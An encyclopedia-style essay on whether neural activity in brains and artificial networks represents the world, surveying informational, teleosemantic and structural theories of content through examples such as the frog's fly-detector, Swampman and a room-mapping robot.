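# Whether neural activity represents the world, in brains and in artificial networks

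## What it means to say that neural activity represents the world

A representation is an internal state of a system that stands for something, usually something outside the system, and that can be accurate or inaccurate. Neuroscientists use representations to explain how brains guide behaviour. AI researchers use the same word for what artificial neural networks learn from data. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about how a physical state could stand for anything at all.

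Take a rat looking for food in a maze, a case that Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) use in *Use and usability*, a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists. Suppose that the rat turns left at a junction and finds the food, and that electrodes in its brain pick up a pattern of firing that occurs at this junction and nowhere else in the maze. A neuroscientist would probably say that the pattern represents the junction. That remark runs three questions together, and an answer to one of them leaves the others open:

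- Is the pattern a representation at all? It might be a mere effect of the junction on the brain, as a tan is an effect of sunlight on skin.
- If it is a representation, what does it represent? The junction is one candidate, but so are the smell of the wall there, the left turn and the nearness of food.
- Do the rat's internal states together form a world model, a connected set of states that stands for the parts of the maze and their relations and that the rat uses to predict or act? A rat could have one state for the junction and another for the food, with nothing to link the two.

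In the encyclopedia article *Mental Representation*, Martínez (2025) calls the first of these the representational status question and the second the content question. Many theorists think the two questions can be answered more or less separately, though some insist on taking them together.

The idea of a world model goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, illustrate a modern version of the idea with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, and the model is the robot's state on a simplified floor plan. The plan leaves out nearly everything about the room but contains enough to determine how the robot should move next. Researchers in reinforcement learning,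 where a system learns by trial and reward, usually expect a world model to capture how actions change the environment as well. Li and colleagues require only a representation of the current state. Their formal criteria are stricter in another way, because they apply to a network's internal workings, and good performance alone does not satisfy them. For example, a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, but it would be odd to say that the table models the game.

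### Vehicle, content and aboutness

The vehicle of a representation is the physical state that does the representing, such as a pattern of firing in the rat, a set of numbers in the robot's network, or ink on a road map. The content is what the representation is about. The two are easy to confuse, but they have different properties. A pattern of firing that lasts a fraction of a second can represent a junction that has been there all week. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point to the word "feature" in research on how artificial networks work inside. Some researchers use it to mean a component of the network, and others a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Finding out what a network represents takes different experiments from finding out which part of it does the representing.

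Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality, a term that has no special connection with intending. The Austrian philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano gave the notion its modern role in 1874, when he proposed it as the distinguishing mark of mental phenomena. Discussion has since centered on how a mental state can be about something that does not exist. Morgan and Piccinini (2017), in *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality*, give the example of Suzy, who goes to Graceland because she wants to meet Elvis. Her desire explains the trip, seemingly because it is for Elvis in particular, but there is no Elvis to meet. Ordinary physical relations, such as kicking a ball, hold only between things that exist.

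The most popular reply is that Suzy stands in a relation to something that does exist, a representation in her head. This helps because the representation can affect other states whether or not its object is real, but we still have to explain what makes it a representation of Elvis. Appealing to people who interpret it doesn't work as a general answer. Printed words may get their meaning from writers and readers (derived intentionality), but on the mainstream view, which Morgan and Piccinini adopt, the aboutness of mental states comes first. A state has original intentionality if it is about something without depending on an interpreter for its meaning.

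### Why error matters

A representation misrepresents when its content does not fit the facts, as when an animal takes a shadow for a predator. A representation can also be about something that does not exist without misrepresenting anything. The belief that Elvis is dead is about a person who no longer exists, and it is true. A wish for a martini that confers eternal life is about a drink that has never existed, but wishes do not misrepresent the facts. Morgan and Piccinini explain the contrast in terms of conditions of satisfaction: content determines what would make a belief true or fulfil a desire.

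Most philosophers hold that a state that cannot misrepresent does not represent. The theory that a state represents whatever causes it breaks this rule. Martínez imagines a red wall in normal light and a white wall lit by a hidden red bulb, both of which produce the same state in an observer. On this theory, the state means "red, or white under red light", and it is correct in both cases. Any other cause would also become part of what the state means, so the state can never be wrong, and calling it correct adds nothing to saying that it occurred. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and much of the later work on content is an attempt to avoid it.

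Representations must also be able to be wrong because scientists use them to explain mistakes. If a rat runs to the arm of a maze where the food lay yesterday, but the food is gone, "it represents the food as being there" explains the run just as well as it would if the food were still there. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a hypothetical artificial network almost carries out a procedure for comparing two inputs. For some pair of different inputs, the internal state that normally marks the two as the same is active, and the network outputs the wrong label. It is natural to say that the network misrepresents the pair as the same, and that this helps to explain the wrong label.

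Working scientists are less committed to the requirement. For *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) surveyed 736 researchers. The great majority of the neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers among them agreed that cognition involves representations. But when shown a description of brain activity, the neuroscientists and psychologists on average neither agreed nor disagreed that the activity "represented" the stimulus. In one scenario, a brain area that responds to faces also responded once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists leaned against saying that it misrepresented the house, and philosophers were less reluctant to say so.

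Favela and Machery take such answers as a sign that the concept is imprecise and may need reform or even elimination. In a commentary, the philosopher Andrew Richmond (2023), who also co-wrote *Use and usability*, objects that the study's design does not suit this conclusion and that the conclusion rests on an implausible assumption about scientific concepts. The house scenario in particular seems weak evidence, because a single stray response could be noise, and a careful neuroscientist might well refuse to call noise an error about houses.

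### Information, usability and use

The word "representation" has looser and stricter senses. Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that in machine learning, a representation is usually just an internal encoding of data that a model can operate on, and engineers don't need to explain what determines its content. Neuroscientists tend to mean a little more. For *Neural Representation*, Vilarroya (2017) asked researchers who had published on brain imaging or on place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot, for their intuitive definitions. He received 102 replies and nearly as many definitions. He thinks most respondents would accept that a neural representation is a pattern of activity that stands for some feature of the environment, but they differed over whether "standing for" means pointing, carrying information, encoding or mapping.

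Baker and colleagues sort these usages into three levels. At Level 1, an internal state represents anything about which it carries information. A person's heart rate represents their excitement. "Carries information" has an exact meaning here, which Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) set out in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*. If *s* is a feature of the world and *r* the internal state, then

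I(s; r) = H(s) − H(s|r)

where H(s) measures the uncertainty about *s* beforehand and H(s|r) the average uncertainty that remains once *r* is known. Say the food lies in one of four arms of the maze, each equally likely. That is two bits of uncertainty. If the rat's brain activity narrows the choice to two equally likely arms, one bit remains, so the activity carries one bit about the location of the food.

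Level 1 lets engineers compare the internal states of networks, and ask which states keep what a task needs and drop the rest, without first settling a philosophical dispute. But it also implies that nearly everything represents something. Green leaves, for example, represent past sunshine. Information also runs both ways, so excitement and heart rate represent each other equally. Finally, Level 1 leaves no room for misrepresentation. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the scene will reach left for a cup on the right, and it seems natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where the cup is. Yet their visual states depend on the scene as reliably as anyone else's, so at Level 1 this does not count as an error.

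At Level 2, a representation must be something the system could use, so the information should also be useful and in a usable format. Usefulness depends on the task. The texture of the maze walls is useless to a rat that only has to find its way through, but useful to one that wants to climb out. Format matters because a system may be unable to extract information that its signals carry. Signals leaving the eye, for example, already carry information about which object is in view, but in a tangled form that no simple readout can extract. Later stages of vision cannot add to that information, because processing can only preserve or lose what the input contains. Their work therefore looks wasteful at Level 1, but it makes sense at Level 2 because it puts the information into a form that the next stage can read.

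Whether the retina represents objects depends on what is reading its activity. A brain with a full visual system can extract an object's identity from that activity, much as someone with the key can read an encrypted file.

At Level 2, a representation can also be wrong. People often see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose an outlet produces the same activity in the brain's face area as a face does. At Level 1, the activity represents "face or outlet" and is correct both times. At Level 2, if the area's task is to find other people, its response to the outlet is a mistake. But the researcher has supplied that task, and when two researchers disagree about what an area is for, Level 2 provides no way to decide who is right. A state could also pass every Level 2 test and have no effect on anything the animal does.

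Level 3 closes that gap by requiring that the system actually use the information. When a person judges which way a cloud of dots is drifting, many parts of the brain carry information about the motion, but perhaps only some of them affect the judgment. Only those count as representing the motion. Level 3 also makes it possible to explain particular mistakes. If someone tries to grasp an object that isn't there, one can look for the internal state whose effects would have been appropriate if the object had been there.

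This standard is hard to meet in a brain, because most manipulations affect whole regions. Causal influence alone also doesn't show what a state represents. A stroke, for example, changes behaviour without revealing what the damaged tissue represented. Level 3 also excludes some states that seem worth including. For example, someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound, without knowing its meaning, has stored something that will guide their behaviour only after they learn the language.

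By the "user" of a representation, Baker and colleagues mean whatever process the neural state feeds into and that performs the task, whether that is the next brain area or the whole animal. They do not mean a little person inside the head who reads the representations, though talk of use may suggest one.

They insist that the levels are not a ranking, since each serves its own kind of research. That is fair, and it resolves some disputes. An engineer who says that a hidden layer "represents the input" and a philosopher who denies it may both be right if they mean different levels. But the levels are not equally relevant to whether a rat models its maze. That question is about how the rat finds the food, so information that plays no part in its behaviour cannot answer it.

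### Activations, probes and interventions

Each unit in an artificial network outputs a number in response to an input. The list of a layer's outputs at one moment is its activation vector. For a layer of 1,000 units, this vector can be pictured as a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Researchers look for vehicles of representation among directions in this space as well as single units, because many now suspect that networks spread each feature over many units.

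A probe is a small predictor that researchers train to estimate some feature of the world from the activations. With the robot vacuum, they would record activations at many spots in the room, fit a weighted sum of them to the robot's true position, and test the formula on fresh recordings. They keep the probe simple because a powerful one might compute the position itself. Neuroscientists do much the same with brain recordings and call it decoding. A successful probe shows that information is present in an accessible form, which is a Level 2 result, but the activity may track a different feature that is correlated with the one being decoded. Pohl and colleagues describe an experiment on how the brain represents the ripeness of apples. If every ripe apple in the experiment is red, a brain state that tracks only colour will let the experimenter decode ripeness.

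In an intervention, researchers change an internal state and observe the effect on behaviour. In an artificial network, they can silence units, paste in activations from another input, or push the activation vector along a chosen direction. For example, they might shift a robot vacuum's activations until a probe decodes its position as "beside the sofa" while the robot is at the door. If the robot then steers as it would beside the sofa, it is using that state as a record of its position. If it just steers badly, the result is little evidence of this, because almost any damage would have the same effect.

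### Five views of what makes a state a representation

Even a clean intervention doesn't settle what makes the shifted state *about* position, rather than just a cause of movement. Defenders of teleosemantics, by Martínez's account the most popular research programme in this area, answer that evolution or learning gave the state a function, and that this function determines its content. Others hold that internal states represent the world when the relations among them mirror relations in the world and the system uses that match. Interpretivists, whom Morgan and Piccinini discuss, think that content depends on whoever explains the system, and that when two interpretations are equally good, there may be no fact about which is correct. Anti-representationalists doubt that the explanation needs content at all, since a fielder can catch a ball by running so that it appears to move at constant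 velocity, without computing where it will land. Supporters of phenomenal intentionality think that aboutness comes from consciousness, so only a conscious mind represents anything in its own right.

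## The view that a state represents what it has the function of indicating

A ringing doorbell is a sign of a visitor whether or not anyone hears it. Natural signs like this don't depend on an interpreter, which makes them an attractive starting point for explaining original intentionality. Perhaps a pattern of firing stands for a junction in a maze much as the ring stands for a visitor. But natural signs alone can't explain how a representation can be wrong, because a ring with nobody at the door isn't a sign of a visitor. Philosophers who take this approach therefore also appeal to function to account for error.

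### Information and indication

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the American philosopher Fred Dretske defined what it takes for a signal *r* to carry the information that *p*:

P(p | r) = 1

In other words, *p* is certain given the signal. Dretske's full definition also allowed for what the receiver already knows. But knowledge itself has content, so he left that part out when he later used the definition to explain content. He called the remaining relation indication.

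The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* adds three qualifications. The probability has to be 1 only under certain background conditions, such as sound wiring in the doorbell. The signal need not be an effect of what it indicates, because the two may share a cause. The regularity need only be local. In Dretske's example, a ring indicates a person at the door in a neighbourhood where only people ring doorbells. If people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels start ringing them, a ring no longer indicates a person.

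A weaker definition requires only that the signal make *p* more likely than it was before:

P(p | r) > P(p)

Shea (2018) uses a version of this in *Representation in Cognitive Science*. He adds that the increase must have a single underlying reason, which helps exclude arbitrary combinations of conditions.

Philosophers have tried out nearly every theory in this family on the frog *Rana pipiens*, which flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving objects. In a pond these are often flies, but the frog will also snap at an airgun pellet. A state of its visual system, R, triggers the snap. In a hypothetical series of 1,000 short periods, a fly crosses the frog's view in 90, an experimenter's pellet crosses it in 10, and nothing crosses it in the other 900. R occurs whenever something crosses and at no other time.

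| Condition | Probability beforehand | Probability given R |
|---|---|---|
| A fly is there | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| A pellet is there | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| A fly or a pellet is there | 0.10 | 1 |

By Dretske's definition, R does not carry the information that a fly is there, because the probability of a fly given R is 0.9 and the definition requires 1. R does carry the information that a fly or a pellet is there. The weaker definition doesn't single out one of the three conditions, since R makes each of them ten times as likely. Choosing the condition that R makes most probable doesn't single out "fly" either, because adding an alternative can't lower a probability, so "fly" can never rank above "fly or pellet".

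So if R means whatever it indicates, or whatever causes it, R means "fly or pellet", and a frog that snaps up a lead pellet has made no mistake. This is the disjunction problem again, and it also arises in cases without error. Suppose Mick talks about the dog he had as a child, and this reminds Scott of his childhood cat. Scott has made no mistake, but if causes fix content, his thought is about either cats or talk of dogs.

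### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Jerry Fodor, who named the disjunction problem, thought that we could identify the right cause by how the other causes depend on it. Take someone who sees a cow on a dark night and thinks "horse". Cows can produce that thought only because horses produce it and a cow in the dark looks like a horse. If horses stopped producing the thought, cows would stop too, but if cows stopped, say because the person bought a better torch, horses would still produce it. The dependence runs one way, so the thought is about horses. Fodor's theory doesn't rely on facts about what the thought is for or how the person came to have it.

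It doesn't work well for the frog. Flies and pellets both set off R by being small, dark and moving, so the frog could not stop responding to pellets that look just like flies without also ceasing to respond to flies. R's links to flies and to pellets both depend on its link to small, dark, moving things. That link depends in turn on R's link to a pattern of light on the retina, so the same reasoning may imply that R represents the frog's own eye.

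A more general difficulty is that Fodor's theory seems to presuppose a notion of normal functioning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Its causal laws are supposed to hold for an "intact" perceiver, since someone drunk or injured enough might respond to anything. If the best account of normal functioning appeals to what perceptual systems evolved to do, the theory becomes a version of the approach Fodor meant it to replace.

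### Four accounts of function

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping helped ancestral animals to survive and breed, so only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. According to the etiological theory of function (an etiology is a causal history), pumping is therefore the heart's function and thumping is a side effect. A part keeps its function even when it can't perform it. We call a pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin defective because secreting melatonin is still its function. This standard comes from the part's history and doesn't imply that anyone *ought* to do anything. A part can also lose a function over time, as penguins' forelimbs lost the function of flight.

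A state R can indicate a fly only if there is a fly, but it can have the function of indicating flies even when there is none. Teleosemantic theories rely on this gap between what a thing is for and what it does. They differ on which part of the system has the relevant function and how it acquired that function.

Dretske's own version, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), relies on learning. Suppose a rat has an internal state that occurs when a light comes on, and that pressing a lever while the light is on produces food. After some trials, the state begins to cause pressing because it indicated the light. In Dretske's term, learning has recruited the state, which now has the function of indicating the light. If a knock on the head produces the same state in the dark, the state misrepresents. Dretske distinguished the cause that triggers a press, which is the state occurring now, from the cause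 that structured the rat so that this state leads to pressing. Content figures in the second cause, since the rat presses partly because of what the state indicated in the past.

By 1988 Dretske allowed that an inborn state could have content, but he held that only content acquired by learning explains behaviour. Frogs don't learn to snap, so on his view the content of R, whatever it is, does not explain the snap.

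Dretske had already run into the problem of saying what such a state means. Certain ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that draw them towards magnetic north, and so down into the oxygen-free mud where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. This is an error if their magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free conditions, but not if the function is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north. Evolution favoured magnets that indicated oxygen-free conditions by indicating that direction. In 1986 Dretske suggested that a state means the distant condition only in a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect it, so that no fixed list of nearby cues could be the content instead. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete once the creature dies and stops learning.

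Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, raises a dilemma about the learning period. If indication requires a probability of 1, the state can never occur in error while the animal is learning, but animals make mistakes throughout training. If the state occurred even once in response to a pellet, it would not indicate flies. If indication requires a lower probability, mistakes are possible, but the state then indicates many things to different degrees. A bird's state might correlate with houseflies, flies, prey and dark specks, each of which correlates with reward, so the theory must still explain which of these the state represents.

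Ruth Millikan, whose main book on the subject appeared in 1984, looked instead at the consumer, the system that acts on a representation. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger, so the slap means danger. It would mean this even if most slaps were false alarms, because its content depends on the occasions that explain why the practice survived. The frog's prey-catching system, which is the consumer of R, has fed frogs only when there was food where the tongue landed. R therefore means "frog food there", and snapping at a pellet is an error.

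The usual complaint is that this puts too much into the content of R. A fly would not have helped a frog if it was infected or if a hungry crow was nearby, so R would seem to mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Gravity and oxygen were also necessary, but Millikan can exclude them because they are always present, and content includes only conditions that vary with the representation. It is less clear that this rule excludes infection, which differs from one fly to the next.

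Karen Neander turned to the system that produces the state. A frog's visual system has never been sensitive to nutritional value, so evolution cannot have favoured it for responding to that. Evolution favoured a disposition to produce R in response to small, dark, moving things. On her view, R therefore represents such things, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has represented it correctly. R can still misrepresent, as when frogs with damage to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own limbs. Neander added a condition about means and ends to rule out R representing the light that reaches the eye. The visual system responds to light as a means of responding to objects, and not the other way round, so R represents the object. *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (Bergman 2021) cites several critics who think that this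 condition fails.

Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to show how Millikan's view differs from Neander's. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy it, and climb a hill each morning to see the red of the rising sun. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt kimu in the valley at dawn. On Neander's view the state means "red", while on Millikan's it means something like "fewer snorf this way", even though a kimu might not recognise a snorf in front of it and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Pietroski thought Millikan's conclusion absurd. Millikan accepted it, and Shea accepts it for creatures this simple, because he thinks our intuitions probably come from imagining that kimu consciously see red.

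Shea's own theory starts from tasks. An outcome is a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly, meaning from varied starting points and despite disturbances, and if one of three processes has stabilised it: natural selection, learning from feedback, or a contribution to the survival of the individual organism. He also counts deliberate design, but sets it aside because the content then comes from the designer's mind. Learning alone can be enough. In an experiment by Wolpert and Landy, people had to touch a screen quickly. They gained 100 points for touching inside one circle and lost 100 for touching inside another that overlapped it, so the overlap was worth nothing. They learned to touch mostly in the part of the first circle outside the overlap. Touching there is now one of their task functions, and we can explain why they do it without asking how evolution made points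 rewarding.

The content of a state is then determined by whichever correlation best explains how the system performs its tasks. Shea allows one other source of content, a structural correspondence that the system exploits. In the frog, R raises the probability that a fly is at a particular place, and evolution stabilised catching flies there. Shea calls the content "flyish" because he sees nothing to decide between "fly" and "flying nutritious object". A pellet is neither, so a frog that snaps at one is in error.

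Shea argues against Neander that contents tied to what an animal can tell apart explain failure poorly. Suppose a toad moves to a place full of small dark things that aren't flies, and starves. On Neander's account the toad has represented everything correctly, whereas on Shea's it keeps representing flies where there are none, which explains why it starves. This seems to me a real advantage of Shea's account if the aim is to explain how behaviour turns out. Neander's content is more useful for explaining how the toad's vision works, because vision scientists generally suppose that the brain represents visible surfaces before any hidden properties.

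### What the frog's state means, if it means one thing

Fodor's main objection to this view was that functions are too coarse to determine what a state represents. If flies and small, dark, moving things always turned up together in the frog's pond, snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other. We can describe the frog's detector as a device for finding either, and its history doesn't favour either description.

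The standard reply is that evolution favours a trait because of what the trait causes. Pumping and thumping also went together in every ancestral heart, but only pumping kept animals alive. So two features can always occur together and still play different roles in the trait's evolution. This reply answers Fodor's version of the objection, and most people in the debate accept it.

This doesn't answer a second version of the problem, which Neander illustrated with an antelope. A gene changes the shape of the animal's haemoglobin, so its blood takes up more oxygen. This lets the antelope climb to richer pasture, where it eats better and so has more young. Every step helped to spread the gene, so it is unclear which one is the gene's function. Similarly, detecting a dark speck helped the frog catch a fly, which helped it get food. None of these is a side effect like thumping, because each was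 a means to the next.

Bergman, following Manolo Martínez, describes the choice along this chain as a trade-off between how often R is true and how much a true R is worth. Suppose that each fly in the pond provides one meal and each pellet none. If R means "small, dark, moving thing", it is true all 100 times it occurs, and a true R is worth 0.9 meals on average. If R means "fly", it is true only 90 times, but a true R is worth a whole meal. Either way, the frog averages 0.9 meals per snap, so its success alone can't determine which content R has.

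Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, divides the problem in two. Certain neurons fire when a small target crosses a dragonfly's view, and the flight they trigger ends in a catch about 95 per cent of the time. Some candidates for what these neurons represent lie along the causal path to them, namely the mosquito, the light it reflects and the pattern on the retina. Artiga thinks Millikan's appeal to the consumer can decide among these, because a pattern on the retina doesn't feed the dragonfly. The other candidates are properties of the mosquito itself, such as being small, nutritious or free of poison. The consumer gives no way to choose among these, because they all helped to explain the dragonfly's success. Including them all in the content would conflict with scientific practice, since no scientist thinks that a dragonfly represents a small, black, nutritious, non-poisonous,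 fitness-enhancing mosquito.

Bergman thinks that no single answer is right, because R is indeterminate in a similar way to the word "bald", which means something but has no exact boundary. He argues that the experts cannot even agree on what a correct theory should say about the frog, and that the best explanation is that there is no fact to agree on. This argument is suggestive but not compelling, since the experts might disagree because they want content to explain different things, as Neander and Shea do. Artiga worries that the indeterminacy will spread to many unconscious states in human brains, to which cognitive science assigns definite contents. Bergman replies that states which take part in inference, as beliefs do, have determinate contents even on a simple teleosemantic theory.

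Function was meant to make room for error, and Dretske saw that an indeterminate function lets us excuse any error by redescribing what the state was for. That is true of the pellet but not of the experimenter's hand, which isn't food, a fly or a small dark speck. A frog that tries to swallow a hand is wrong on every candidate function that anyone defends. So functions do give R the capacity to misrepresent, even if they leave some cases open.

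### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that a random collision of particles produces an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman walks, talks and jokes as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends can't tell the difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing. If functions come from history, no part of him has a function. If content also comes from function, he has no beliefs about anything, which most people find very hard to accept.

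Dretske tried to weaken the intuition that Swampman represents things. He imagined a storm in a junkyard assembling a perfect copy of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle on the "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Nobody designed this gauge to do anything, so it isn't broken, though we are inclined to say it is. Perhaps we make the same mistake about Swampman. Millikan and Neander argued that intuitions are the wrong test anyway. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but wasn't H2O would not be water, whatever we were inclined to call it. Similarly, if representation by nature depends on history, a creature without a history could seem to represent things without doing so.

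Neither reply helps much if Swampman is conscious. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that already looks like a state with content. Dretske denied that Swampman has experiences, because he thought experience depends on content. Those who think consciousness depends only on the present state of the brain can't agree with him.

Shea gives a positive argument that history matters to content, though only in simple systems. Suppose that two devices come into being by accident. Catcher reliably grabs moving objects, while Misser reliably reaches a little too far to one side, so that they glance off the edge of its hand. Another accident then makes Catcher behave just like Misser. If present dispositions set the standard, Catcher is now succeeding at something new rather than making mistakes, and we could never say that a system was reliably getting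 something wrong. A history of feedback from catching things would make its misses count as mistakes. That history can be short, so Swampman would acquire contents of this kind soon after he began to learn from his surroundings.

The argument is good, but it covers less than the thought experiment does. Shea allows that Swampman may have conscious states and thoughts with content from the start, with that content fixed by something other than history. This makes the objection much weaker, but it also leaves a person's beliefs, the case that made Swampman interesting, unexplained.

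### Content from the correction of errors

Shea rejects defining a state's function by its future benefits to the system, rather than by its past, for two reasons. Almost any behaviour could turn out to be beneficial through a run of lucky accidents, so there would be far too many functions. And a future benefit can't explain why the system behaves as it does today.

Buckner's view is also forward-looking, but it appeals to how a system corrects itself. An animal might mistake a plastic decoy for a duck and, because of what it has learned about ducks, expect quacking and feathers. When the decoy doesn't quack, the animal adjusts, giving more weight to quacking and less to shape in future. After enough such corrections, the state that the decoy triggered responds to ducks and seldom to decoys. Buckner proposes that this state meant "duck" all along, because its content is the property it would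 most probably come to indicate better if error-correction, working properly in that environment, changed it at all.

His model is a network that Gluck and Myers proposed for the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. The network is trained to predict its next input, and it has fewer units in the middle than at either end, so it can't store every pattern separately. It must separate patterns that lead to different outcomes and merge those that lead to the same one. Over time, its internal clusters tend to form around groups of features that really occur together, which in an animal's surroundings often belong to natural kinds such as ducks.

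The animal can tell that it was wrong without first knowing what its state means, because it only compares what it expected to sense with what it senses. So the account isn't circular, though it may look that way. The animal also doesn't need to know where its corrections will lead, and nothing in the future has to affect the present.

Buckner's daughter, aged three, saw her first tiger and called it a "big kitty". It is more natural to say that she was thinking of cats and made a mistake, because she was ready to learn from it. If the content of her concept depended on what she could already tell apart, it would have covered cats, tigers and probably a few dogs, and she would have been right. Frogs show no such readiness to learn. As Fodor put it, "they are prepared to go on going for bee-bees forever". On Buckner's account, the frog's state R therefore lacks this richer kind of content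 and has at most a simpler kind that comes from evolution. This doesn't settle whether R means "fly" or "speck", but it helps explain why the question of content seems so much harder for the frog than for the child.

The account also suggests experiments. Ravens hide food, and they guard it more carefully when another raven is watching. Sceptics hold that ravens respond only to the direction of the other bird's gaze and represent nothing about seeing. In 2016 Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner trained ravens to look through a peephole to find food that a person was hiding. The ravens then hid their own food beside an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of a raven next door. They had no gaze to follow because no other bird was in view, but they behaved as they did when another raven could see them. Buckner concludes that the ravens had represented seeing before they encountered a peephole,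 since they could extend the same state to a new cue, though some sceptics remain unconvinced.

This theory still depends partly on history. The definition requires error-correction that functions properly, which raises the old question of what makes functioning proper. The corrections also start from simpler sensory states, which Buckner says get their contents from evolution and basic learning. Swampman would be able to correct his errors from the start, but it isn't obvious that his expectations would be about anything. Buckner also won't ascribe a content that the animal could never learn to track any better, whereas Shea allows that a frog can represent flies even if it will never distinguish them from specks.

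### Optimisation in place of evolution

On a more general version of the functional view, which doesn't mention organisms, a symbol means whatever some process optimised it to reflect accurately. Such processes include natural selection, learning and deliberate revision. This version explains why a symbol is about the thing it reflects but the thing is not about the symbol, even though each carries information about the other. A street map is about the streets because the cartographer changes the map to fit them and does not change the streets.

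The cartographer has thoughts about streets, so the explanation seems to rest on a mind whose own contents need explaining. This would lead to a regress if all optimisation required a mind, but evolution and simple learning optimise without one. Lies are harder to explain, because a liar chooses words for their effect on the listener, not for their accuracy. The words presumably keep their ordinary meaning because speakers in a community correct one another's use of them.

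Training an artificial network is literally optimisation, so on this version its internal states are candidates for content whether or not networks resemble organisms. But the frog's problem arises here too. Suppose that engineers train a network to pick out photographs of cows, and that every cow in the training set stands on grass. A state that tracks cows and a state that tracks cow-shaped things on grass would earn the same score. For a network that learns to predict text, the rival candidates for what a state represents include the text itself, and a later section discusses whether training could favour anything beyond it.

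## The view that a representation is an internal structure that mirrors the world and is used

On this view, a set of internal states represents part of the world because relations among the states preserve relations among things in the world, and because the system uses this match to get something done. A road map is an example. Dots for Paris and Berlin are little help to a driver unless the roads and distances between the dots match those between the cities. By contrast, the frog snaps when its state R occurs, no matter how R is related to its other states. Many philosophers think the clearest cases of representation in the brain are like the map.

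Robert Cummins, Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, and William Ramsey have defended versions of the view. In *Structural representations*, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) work out in detail what it means for the structure to be used. A structure can mirror something without looking like it. Someone who imagines an orange has nothing orange in their head. Craik's example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like a tide but "works in the same way in certain essential respects". O'Brien and Opie call this second-order resemblance, because the two systems share a pattern of relations without sharing the properties of the things related.

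### Four rooms and four internal states

Shea gives the formal definition. Let V be a relation among internal states (the vehicles), and H a relation among things in the world. There is a structural correspondence between V and H if some function *f* assigns a thing to every vehicle, leaves out none of the things, and satisfies this condition for every pair of vehicles:

V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

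Two vehicles stand in the internal relation exactly when the things assigned to them stand in the worldly relation. If each thing has only one vehicle, the mapping is an isomorphism. Shea needs only a homomorphism, a looser mapping that lets several vehicles stand for the same thing, since a brain might well use two cells for one place.

Suppose a robot lives in a house with a kitchen, a hall, a study and a bedroom. The hall has a door to each of the other three rooms, and another door connects the study and the bedroom. The robot has four internal states, *k*, *h*, *s* and *b*, one for each room. Some pairs of states are linked, meaning that activity in one spreads to the other.

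| Rooms | Door between them? | Link between their states? | Link after damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen and hall | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hall and study | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hall and bedroom | Yes | Yes | No |
| Study and bedroom | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kitchen and study | No | No | No |
| Kitchen and bedroom | No | No | No |

Before the damage, the links match the doors for all six pairs, so there is a structural correspondence, which the robot can use to plan. Suppose it is in the kitchen and its charger is in the bedroom. It activates *b* and lets the activity spread one link at a time. The first step reaches *h* and *s*, and the second reaches *k* by way of *h*. The robot therefore goes through the hall to the bedroom. It found this route, the shortest at two doors, before leaving the kitchen.

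If the link between *h* and *b* is cut, activity from *b* reaches *s* first, then *h*, then *k*, so the robot goes from the kitchen to the hall, the study and finally the bedroom, even though an open door connects the hall to the bedroom. It takes this detour because its internal structure misrepresents the two rooms as having no door between them. A false link could do more harm than a missing one, since a link between *k* and *b* would make the robot drive into the kitchen wall.

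### The job that a representation has to do

Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, asks what a physical state must do in a system to function as a representation. He calls this the job-description challenge and complains that philosophers have neglected it because they focused on what determines content. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, illustrates the challenge with a physiologist who says that kidneys use representations to filter blood. After hearing about the kidney's filtering units and the hormones that regulate them, we might reasonably ask what the word "representation" adds to the explanation. Ramsey wants neuroscientists to face the same question. Their answer should show how a state can be about something, how it can be wrong, and how its content is relevant to what it causes, without assuming a little person inside who interprets it.

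Ramsey argues that mere detectors, which he calls receptors, are not representations. The infrared sensor in an automatic tap responds to hands and turns on the water. The handle of an ordinary tap also turns on the water, and nobody thinks it represents anything. We can describe the sensor completely as a relay, without saying that it represents hands.

He doesn't think Dretske's appeal to function helps. Someone might plant a tree where it will give shade at a certain time of day. The planter exploits the fact that the shadow depends on the sun's position, but does so to keep cool. The shadow would have a representational job only if someone used it to learn about the sun, as with a sundial.

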